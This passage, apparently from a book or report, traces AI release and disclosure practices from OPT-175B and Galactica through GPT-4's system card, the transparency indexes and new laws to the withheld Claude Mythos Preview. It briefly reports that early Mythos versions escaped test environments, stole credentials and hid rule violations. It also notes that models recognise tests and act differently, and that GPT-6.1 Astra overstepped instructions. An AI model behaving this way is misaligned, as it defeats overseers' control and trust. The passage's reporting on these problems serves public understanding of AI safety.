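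In April 2024 Gabriel and many co-authors, including academics from several universities, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. It considers systems that can plan and act on a user's behalf, and examines in more detail some of the risks that the 2021 report had marked as anticipated, such as manipulation and excessive trust in systems that seem human. The assistants it describes were more autonomous than those on the market, so it addressed them at an earlier stage than the 2021 report had addressed language models. By then, however, Google had been offering its chatbot to the public for about a year.

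## OPT-175B and Galactica, 2022: documented risks and open access

DeepMind published its measurements of Gopher's faults, but nobody outside the company could repeat them. On 3 May 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced the language model OPT-175B and argued that responsible developers should give other researchers access to their models. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says that people without direct access to a model cannot easily design ways to detect or reduce its harms. That work then falls to the few organisations rich enough to have such models.

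In the *OPT* technical paper, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) went further: they wanted the whole research community to define terms such as "harm" and "bias", which they thought possible only "when models are available for study". The people who called for GPT-2's release in 2019 had mostly defended scientific openness and doubted the danger. Meta now argued that openness was part of being responsible.

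Another argument for open access was that it would reduce emissions, since laboratories without access to an existing model have to train their own, as Meta did when it built OPT-175B to match GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 500 for GPT-3, though failed runs, experiments and smaller models roughly doubled OPT's total.

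Both arguments support giving researchers access. Neither requires a company to give the model to everyone, and at first Meta did not.

### What Meta released with OPT-175B

Anyone could download the smaller versions of OPT. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories had to apply for access to the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters. The licence prohibited commercial use.

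Meta also published its training code and the team's logbook. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 992 processors and had to restart it by hand at least 35 times over two months because of hardware failures. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy and made smaller adjustments to the weights. Papers usually leave out these details. Among its reasons for publishing them, Meta cited the Partnership on AI's recommendations, which included reporting computing power, so the voluntary guidance had some effect. The logbook is also useful to anyone who wants to build a large model, whatever their purpose.

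OPT-175B performed poorly in tests of bias and toxicity. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark uses 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, to measure how often a model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely. An unbiased model would score 50%. OPT-175B scored 69.5% and GPT-3 67.2%, and OPT-175B did worse in seven of the nine categories. It was also more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data, which may also explain why it was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech.

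Zhang and colleagues knew of methods for reducing toxicity but applied none of them, because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment", and the model card ruled out any real-world use. The restricted licence was therefore consistent with their findings, unlike the terms of many of the releases described so far. But they ran the tests after training the model. They also criticised the practice of feeding models as much data as possible with little selection, although they had followed it themselves. In their datasheet, they acknowledged that some of the documents concern people, but elsewhere answered "No" to whether the data relates to people, which let them skip the questions about consent.

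*Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (Meta AI, 2022) reports that by 26 July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested the model and Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries. These figures cannot be used to calculate an acceptance rate, because only the first counts individuals. Far more people could examine OPT-175B than Gopher, but Meta still chose who they were. The post's title mentions protein design, quantum physics and translation. These may be good uses of a language model, but none of them is research into its harms, which Meta had given as a main reason for sharing it.

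### Galactica's purpose and known faults

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists cope with the volume of research. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) noted that a single preprint server had received an average of 516 papers a day that May. A search engine points to documents, but Galactica was supposed to use what it had learned from them to write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes itself. Its training data included 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes, and its largest version had 120 billion parameters.

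Taylor and colleagues put special markers around the references in Galactica's training text so that the model learned to predict which citation should come next. Unlike RETRO, it did not retrieve information from a database. It predicted the citations that authors had actually used better than the search tools they tested, and larger versions did better. But a model that generates references can also produce plausible ones to papers that do not exist. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged the more general problem that a model that stores information in its weights may blend facts together, which researchers call hallucination.

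Taylor and colleagues had hoped that carefully chosen data would make a better model, and in some respects it did. Galactica scored 60.5% on CrowS-Pairs, closer to the ideal than OPT-175B's score, and produced much less toxic text. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests truthfulness, it chose the correct answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT-175B. They called Galactica's result "still low" and inferred that poor data could not be the only reason language models do badly on the test.

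The Galactica paper's section on limitations covers six, including missing paywalled papers and a bias towards popular citations, but it does not cover the invention of facts. The developers listed a way of verifying the model's output under future work and called it critical for production use. In Meta AI's model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, they warned more bluntly that the model was "often prone to hallucination", especially on less-cited concepts, and advised against production use without safeguards. Readers are also least likely to notice mistakes about less-cited concepts.

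### Two days online

Meta put Galactica on a public website where anyone could type a request. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts that the company promoted its ability to summarise literature, solve mathematical problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, described Galactica inconsistently. In one post he wrote that it would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas. In another, which the blog post *Generating research papers reveals our cliches* quotes, he wrote that it "won't write papers automatically for you" but would make writing them easier.

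Every Galactica output carried a warning that it might be unreliable. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about topics he knew and found the answers wrong or biased in every case, though they "sounded right and authoritative". When he asked for research on building 3D human figures from images, it produced a fictitious paper and code repository and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. Black feared that people would cite such papers and that others would copy the citations. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus judged Galactica's encyclopedia article about him 85% false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

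Emily Bender, the co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", called the errors "entirely predictable". Meta's own model card had predicted them.

Other users found that the demo refused whole subjects. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Meta presumably meant its filters to prevent offensive output, but they also made the tool useless to a doctor reading about HIV. Bender and colleagues had found the same fault in lists of banned words.

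Meta took the demo down on 17 November and described it as paused. LeCun wrote: "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps a driver without replacing one. The comparison fits a scientist who checks every reference, but not one who uses Galactica because there are too many papers to read, which was the problem Taylor and colleagues set out to solve.

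A year later Meta's staff were more self-critical. Joelle Pineau, its head of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had been a research project and that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations. She said the company withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced an account from inside the project, which said that an overstretched team of eight had released the demo "without checks", trusting that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough. The team had also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, to help with further training. Meta could have pursued this sensible aim with a few hundred invited scientists, as it had with OPT-175B.

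### Why the reception differed

OPT-175B had the same fault. In an example that Zhang and colleagues printed in their paper, the model was given the heading "1. Introduction" and wrote a fluent account of a made-up measure of neural networks, with made-up results. The example did not cause a comparable outcry.

| | OPT-175B | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Main intended users | Researchers | Researchers who study language models for science |
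| Claim at launch | A match for GPT-3 that others could study | A new way to use scientific knowledge |
| Who could try it | Approved applicants | Anyone with a web browser |
| Warning | Premature for commercial use | Prone to hallucinate |
| Bias score (50% is ideal) | 69.5% | 60.5% |

The intended users explain little, since Meta named researchers in both cases. Nor did the better-behaved model get the better reception.

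Ease of access explains more of the difference in reception. Anyone could test Galactica in seconds and post the result, whereas an OPT-175B user needed Meta's approval and, by the company's estimate, 16 specialised processors. OPT-175B had caused little controversy among approved researchers, but in August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot built by training OPT-175B further on conversations. The chatbot proved embarrassing, and Vice recalls that it made "offensive and untrue" statements.

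Open access cannot fully explain Galactica's reception, because OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public two weeks later. Both models stated falsehoods with confidence, and both companies admitted it, yet ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Meta, unlike OpenAI, had offered its model as a guide to the scientific literature, so invented citations were a failure at the model's main task, whereas in a general chatbot they are a nuisance. But ChatGPT was also easier to use, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so the comparison does not show how much the companies' claims about their models mattered.

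The letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* offers another explanation, that people reasonably hold large companies to a higher standard. This might help explain why the public was kinder to OpenAI, then much smaller than Meta, but it cannot explain why OPT-175B and Galactica, both Meta models, were received differently. Most likely, open access exposed Galactica's errors and Meta's claims made them look worse, though a few launches in one year are weak evidence for any general rule.

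### BLOOM's charter and licence

BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, took a different approach to openness with BLOOM, which it released in July 2022. The French national research agency, CNRS, reports in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* that BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages, including 20 African ones. BigScience trained it on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer.

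The participants drafted an ethical charter together while the model was still, in the charter's words, "the future Large Language Model", and specialists in ethics and law revised it. The charter commits them to values including inclusivity, openness and responsibility. The case study *BigScience* (2022) credits it with shaping the training data, the model and the release. Of the ethics documents described so far, the charter had the best chance of affecting what its developers built. The choice of languages is evidence that it did, and answers Bender and colleagues' complaint that large models served few language communities. But the charter contains no test that BLOOM had to pass, and on misuse it refers readers to the licence and model card.

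*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains how BigScience chose its licence. BigScience first considered a ban on commercial use, like Meta's, but found "commercial" hard to define and often irrelevant to harm, since a charity can also misuse a model. The licence instead prohibits particular uses, which BigScience chose with the help of the model card and the draft EU AI Act. These prohibitions describe what the developers feared better than a commercial ban would, but they are no easier to enforce, because BigScience cannot see what people do with their copies.

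### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back, because deleting the original files does not delete other people's copies. Meta switched off Galactica's website but left the weights available to researchers, and the code-sharing site Hugging Face still offers them. The largest version has been downloaded from there 701 times in a month.

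Vetting recipients limits access only until one of them leaks the files. If each of the 668 entities with access to OPT-175B independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^668, or about 49%. Meta made researchers fill in a form to get its next major model, Llama, in February 2023. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. Within about a week of the release, someone posted a link to Llama's weights on the message board 4chan.

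Defenders of openness reply that the permanence of a release is a problem only if the model is dangerous, and that it also protects researchers, who can repeat an experiment years later without the developer's approval. The Decoder observed in November 2022 that comparable models were already public and that the expected flood of fake news had not appeared. This was a reasonable answer for models as weak as OPT-175B and Galactica.

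Open access is less reassuring for stronger models because, as the Singapore Consensus warns, users can often strip the safeguards from open weights. The cost of hardware still limits who can run the largest models, but smaller ones keep improving. In November 2026 Willison reported that Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, could interpret model weights while running on his laptop. He needed no company's permission, which is what Meta's researchers had wanted for outsiders in 2022, but no company could have stopped him if he had been trying something harmful.

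## System cards, 2023–2026: from GPT-4 to reports required by law

On 14 March 2023, four months after Meta closed Galactica's website, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 and published a 98-page document about it. The main part, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), described what the model could do, and a long supplement, the *GPT-4 System Card*, described the harms it might cause. The document covered GPT-4's behaviour in detail but included almost no information about how OpenAI had made it.

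*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits GPT-4 with setting a pattern for the industry by presenting benchmark results, safety findings and admitted weaknesses together. DeepMind had done the same for Gopher, but it kept that model private, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4 as a product.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice developers call red teaming. More than 50 experts took part, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They tested an early version with few safeguards as well as later versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more requests.

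The system card covers 12 areas of risk, including privacy, weapons, cybersecurity and the economy. The launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts in general answers, and 29 points higher when it had to keep to a text it was given. Like Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, OpenAI warned that greater accuracy can make the remaining errors more dangerous.

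The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. But the centre could not train the model further, as someone determined to misuse it might, and had no access to the version that OpenAI launched, which was better at solving problems.

OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that their work was not a comprehensive evaluation. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the experts spent 10 to 40 hours each on the model and that most were paid about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year.

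OpenAI removed some erotic material from the data before training GPT-4, but the testing began so late that it could affect only the safeguards and the launch. OpenAI did not state any test result that would have stopped the launch. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He said the company had judged its safeguards effective enough to go ahead.

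One of the 12 risks was acceleration, the danger that a launch would push rivals into a race and lower safety standards. OpenAI asked forecasters what would reduce this risk, and they suggested delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicising it more quietly. OpenAI included the forecast in the system card, doubted that quiet publicity would achieve much, and launched without the extra delay. It was unusually candid to publish advice it did not follow, but the decision also shows that the analysis had little influence on the launch date.

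### Two reasons for secrecy

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. Its one-sentence explanation cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable. Four years earlier, OpenAI had cited the danger of misuse when it withheld GPT-2. Sutskever now said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," according to Fortune (2023).

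Neither competition nor safety justifies everything OpenAI withheld. Competition is a reason to keep details from rivals, but not from an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on what to publish. Safety is a reason to hide a method that others could use to build a dangerous model, but a poor reason to hide the training run's carbon emissions or how the company treated the people who rated the model's answers.

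Sasha Luccioni, who had co-written the account of NeurIPS's 2022 ethics review, raised those two omissions. She also told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results "that I can't verify or replicate". Many researchers shared her frustration, according to Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023). In Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus accused OpenAI and Microsoft of "substituting press releases for science".

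The objection is too broad, because outsiders could check some of the claims. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it questions and count its mistakes, and OpenAI published its testing software to help them. But outsiders could not check claims that depended on the training data. A model may do well on an exam because the answers were in its training data, so OpenAI searched that data for its test questions. It found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had been included by accident, and left out the BIG-bench results. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that search for the other tests.

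The same problem affected OpenAI's most useful contribution to anticipation. Its researchers had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities before training ended, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts were mostly accurate on one set of programming problems. A lab that can forecast abilities can prepare safeguards earlier or decide not to train the model. But OpenAI's graphs showed computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see how well the method had worked but couldn't learn how much computing power GPT-4 had used, which they would need to know to apply the method.

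Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote, "It's a product. Not science." Makers of other risky products, such as medicines, also keep secrets from competitors, but they have to show their evidence to a regulator, which OpenAI did not have to do in 2023.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Governments first sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, Google and other companies agreed at the White House to publish a report with every major public release of a model more powerful than existing ones. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover testing before deployment and public transparency, including about how governments and other outsiders are involved in the tests.

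Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, available to anyone through its developer website and to paying users of its Gemini app. Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, called it "our most advanced model for complex tasks" and reported that it led on common tests of coding, mathematics and science. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing report, Google said one was coming.

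The six-page model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that one specialist in AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it replaced the second promise with a sentence about possible updates to the card itself. A longer report followed in late June, three months after the public started using the model.

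On 29 August about 60 British lawmakers from across the parties accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI UK is an activist group whose volunteers had written to their MPs. The signatories objected that the card contained no real detail about outside testing, and that Google would not tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. The Bishop of Oxford, one of the signatories, said Google had betrayed "the trust necessary for responsible innovation".

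Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the launch on 25 March. The institute's tests therefore could not have influenced the decision to launch, though they might have affected later versions.

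Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The White House pledge tied a report to each major release, and Google released this model without one. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication and called for independent testers only "as appropriate", so Google could argue that a late card and some unnamed testers were enough. Labelling the model "experimental" helped that argument, but the lawmakers were right that the label made no difference to users. Google had told users the model was the best available without telling them what its safety tests had found.

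### Other missing reports of 2025

Other labs' reporting also had gaps. In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. This reasoning fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covers only models that advance the state of the art. It also lets a company with one very strong model exempt all its weaker ones, however many people use them. Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's for Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July with no system card and published a short one in August.

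Google DeepMind also became more reluctant to publish research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing mainly current and former staff, that the company had introduced tougher checks and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some of the staff said the company was reluctant to release findings that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Google said its new policies still allowed researchers to publish. An embargo is milder than the changes Google's lawyers had made to papers in 2020. But a model can be replaced within six months of its launch, so a delayed finding about its faults may come too late for its users.

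### Measuring transparency

The best evidence about whether companies were disclosing less comes from a yearly survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They designed *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to provide data they thought the debate lacked. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its main model, from the sources of the training data to the company's policy on whistleblowers.

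| Year | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to companies being asked for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) required companies to submit reports, and they published new information on an average of more than 16 items each.

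The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made many items stricter. Only nine of the original 100 stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. It also added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, and the researchers compiled reports for companies that would not write their own. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, not far below the 2024 mean, while the other six averaged 25. Much of the apparent fall therefore reflects which companies the researchers scored and how they collected the information.

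Part of the decline is real, though. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Wan and colleagues found that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, even on criteria that had not changed. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. The Israeli firm AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

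Companies disclosed much more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, the problem that had made GPT-4's exam scores hard to check. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities because good test scores attract customers, while disclosing risks exposes them to lawsuits.

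The companies' reasons for withholding information had hardly changed since GPT-4. Anthropic said that the information for 27 items was proprietary. Google declined to disclose its computing power because the figure might reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. IBM disclosed almost everything and scored 95. It risked less by disclosing, since its model cost about $10 million to build and was not at the frontier, and its business customers want to know what they are buying. The index measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company can score well by accurately describing a careless process.

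### Longer cards in 2026

By 2026 critics no longer usually complained that the leading labs' reports were missing. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 recent model and system cards, along with other launch documents. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly a third the length of a novel, and Anthropic's were the longest. Anthropic published one even for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the public. Free Systems' index, *Model Cards*, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Even xAI published an extensive card, its first, for Grok 4.6.

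A system card's length does not measure its quality. A card can be long because the developer tested for many dangers, because it prints many sample conversations, or because the model did badly and the developer had to explain the results. A very short card is a warning sign, since six pages leave no room for the details of a serious test. Beyond some point, though, extra pages mostly reduce the number of people who read the card. Campsie and colleagues note that outsiders now depend on Zvi Mowshowitz's book-length reviews to find out what the cards contain.

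Comparing the cards is harder still. Some consist mainly of capability scores, while others say more about safety or how the company decided to release the model. Two labs may report the same test but use different versions of it or give their models different tools. A customer comparing how readily two models help with a cyberattack may find no test that both labs ran in the same way. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that this makes its own results less certain. A common set of tests would make the cards easier to compare but would not solve this problem, since a model might recognise those tests too.

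### What the law requires

Two laws and one executive order have replaced some of the promises. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its penalties for them apply from August 2026. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early federal access to new models.

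| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | If the developer does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, summaries of risks from internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents | The public gets the framework and reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
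| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data and technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and notice of serious incidents | The public gets the data summary; the EU's AI Office can obtain the rest | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
| US framework of 2026 | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | The federal government | The order sets no penalty, as taking part is voluntary |

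SB 53 comes closest to making the system card compulsory. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places the most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish the results of their catastrophic risk tests no later than the day they deploy the model, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

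Under these terms, a launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal. The Act treats a model as deployed once other people can use it, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it, so calling the model "experimental" would not have entitled Google to an extra three weeks. However, Google does not disclose how much computing power it uses, so outsiders could not have confirmed that the model was above the threshold.

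Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. The state can penalise a developer for breaking that framework or for misleading the public, but not for setting lenient limits. The fine is also small for a large company. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million under European law, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

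European law requires more of developers but less disclosure to the public. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk as well as describe it. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, under which they send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model. Officials can therefore read the details that OpenAI withheld from everyone in 2023, but the code only encourages companies to consider publishing this material. By late 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta had refused to sign and must show compliance another way.

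Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher on the transparency index than those that did not. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, do not credit it for the difference because it appeared halfway through their study. They did find one early effect on content, which was that Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its safety framework, matching the code's list. They also expect the compulsory summary to improve disclosure of training data, on which companies have scored badly in every edition of the index.

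The American framework is the only one of the three designed around access before release, when a finding can still change the decision to release a model. It is also the least clear. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face licensing in practice. A company that expects such treatment has a strong reason to cooperate. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public could not learn what the government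 tests for or what result would lead it to block a model.

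## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: two models held back

Most of these rules apply to models that a company releases, but in 2026 two companies each tested a new model and then announced that they would withhold it from the public. On 7 April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had overstepped its instructions in the company's own tests. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 seven years earlier, but mainly because staff who experimented with the model found its output alarming. The 2026 decisions followed formal testing and are the clearest evidence so far that a company's risk analysis can change what it releases.

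### A system card for a model few people could use

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, the system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long and is the first Anthropic has published for a model it did not sell. In the card, Anthropic said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing its next models for general use and their safeguards. Anthropic also included tests of political bias and users' wellbeing, though it admitted that these mattered less for a model with so few users.

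The card covers much more than the reason for the decision. Its cybersecurity section is seven pages long, about 3% of the total. The section on alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers intend, is 91 pages long, and another 39 pages are about whether the model might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic published more of the cybersecurity evidence in a separate technical blog post.

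Anthropic's staff wrote the card, but outsiders did some of the testing. Government organisations and other groups examined the model for cyber risks, loss of human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful manipulation. Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist assessed the model's welfare. The card presents these findings largely in Anthropic's words, which can be inaccurate. The day after publication, the company corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

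Claude Mythos Preview showed signs during training that it would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely. It was the first time the company had done this, and it wanted to check that the model would not damage its own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A day is a short time for such a review, and Anthropic wrote that it found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. But the review treated use inside the company as a risk in its own right, and a check just before launch would have come too late to address that risk.

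### What the tests found

*Overview*, an online summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview passed 100% of the tasks in Cybench and scored 0.83 on CyberGym, both standard tests of cybersecurity skill. The AI vendor WaveSpeedAI reports that the model was also the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's full simulation of taking over a network. The institute's result is the most useful of the three because the institute is a government body with no model to sell, and because Cybench can no longer measure improvement once a model has a perfect score.

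Anthropic was less concerned about Mythos Preview's other risks. It judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that the model could not yet speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. It was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model, because Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend.

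Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, and *Overview* reports that the rate of destructive actions in tests fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as higher than for its previous models, though still very low. These assessments are consistent because risk depends on how much damage a model does when it misbehaves, as well as on how often it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

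Early internal versions behaved worse than the final one. *Overview* reports that they escaped from restricted test environments, stole login details and covered up violations of their rules. Anthropic candidly included such behaviour in the card and continued training the model instead of abandoning it.

### A decision that Anthropic's policy did not require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for assessing and limiting the dangers of more capable models. Mythos Preview was the first model the company assessed under the policy's third version. In a footnote to the card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

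One reading of the footnote is that the policy failed, since it would have let Anthropic sell a model that the company itself thought too risky to sell. A more charitable reading is that the policy concerns other dangers. Anthropic assessed four risks under it: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. An ordinary criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers does not fit any of them. On either reading, no written rule required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the company could have changed its mind without breaking one.

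Anthropic had loosened the policy only two months before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February the company rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Anthropic reasoned that a developer who pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals. It then made its most restrictive release decision under this looser policy. A company's written commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to how cautiously it will act.

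The new policy also caused a dispute over timing. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own deadline. Anthropic treated 7 April, the day it published the card, as the deployment date, but the post disputes this with evidence about the launch partners. If partners were already using the model under conditions that counted as deployment, the discussion was late.

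A short delay probably did little harm, but the dispute shows a weakness of self-assessment, because Anthropic both set the deadline and decided when the countdown began. California can penalise a developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law. Anthropic's framework under that law is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy, so a breach of the voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law.

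Anthropic removed passages from an accompanying report on misalignment risk, but it showed them to an internal team responsible for challenging the analysis and to technical staff more broadly. In the report, it promised to show them to some outside reviewers too, and to ask everyone who read them whether the cuts were appropriate. The reviewers could comment on the cuts but not reverse them. In 2020, Google had not even let Gebru read the objections to her paper.

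### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for the selected organisations Project Glasswing. It chose organisations that maintain important software infrastructure and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. WaveSpeedAI lists Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and Amazon Web Services among the founding participants.

The case for Glasswing is that defenders need more time than attackers. A defender who finds a flaw has to confirm it, write and test a fix, and persuade everyone who uses the software to install it, while an attacker only has to exploit the flaw before the fix is installed. If both receive the same model on the same day, the attacker has less to do. This is especially true of zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit these by itself in major operating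 systems and web browsers.

Glasswing also gave the defenders the dangerous model itself, which avoided a weakness of OpenAI's plan for GPT-2. The Grover team could not get GPT-2's weights for its research on fake news.

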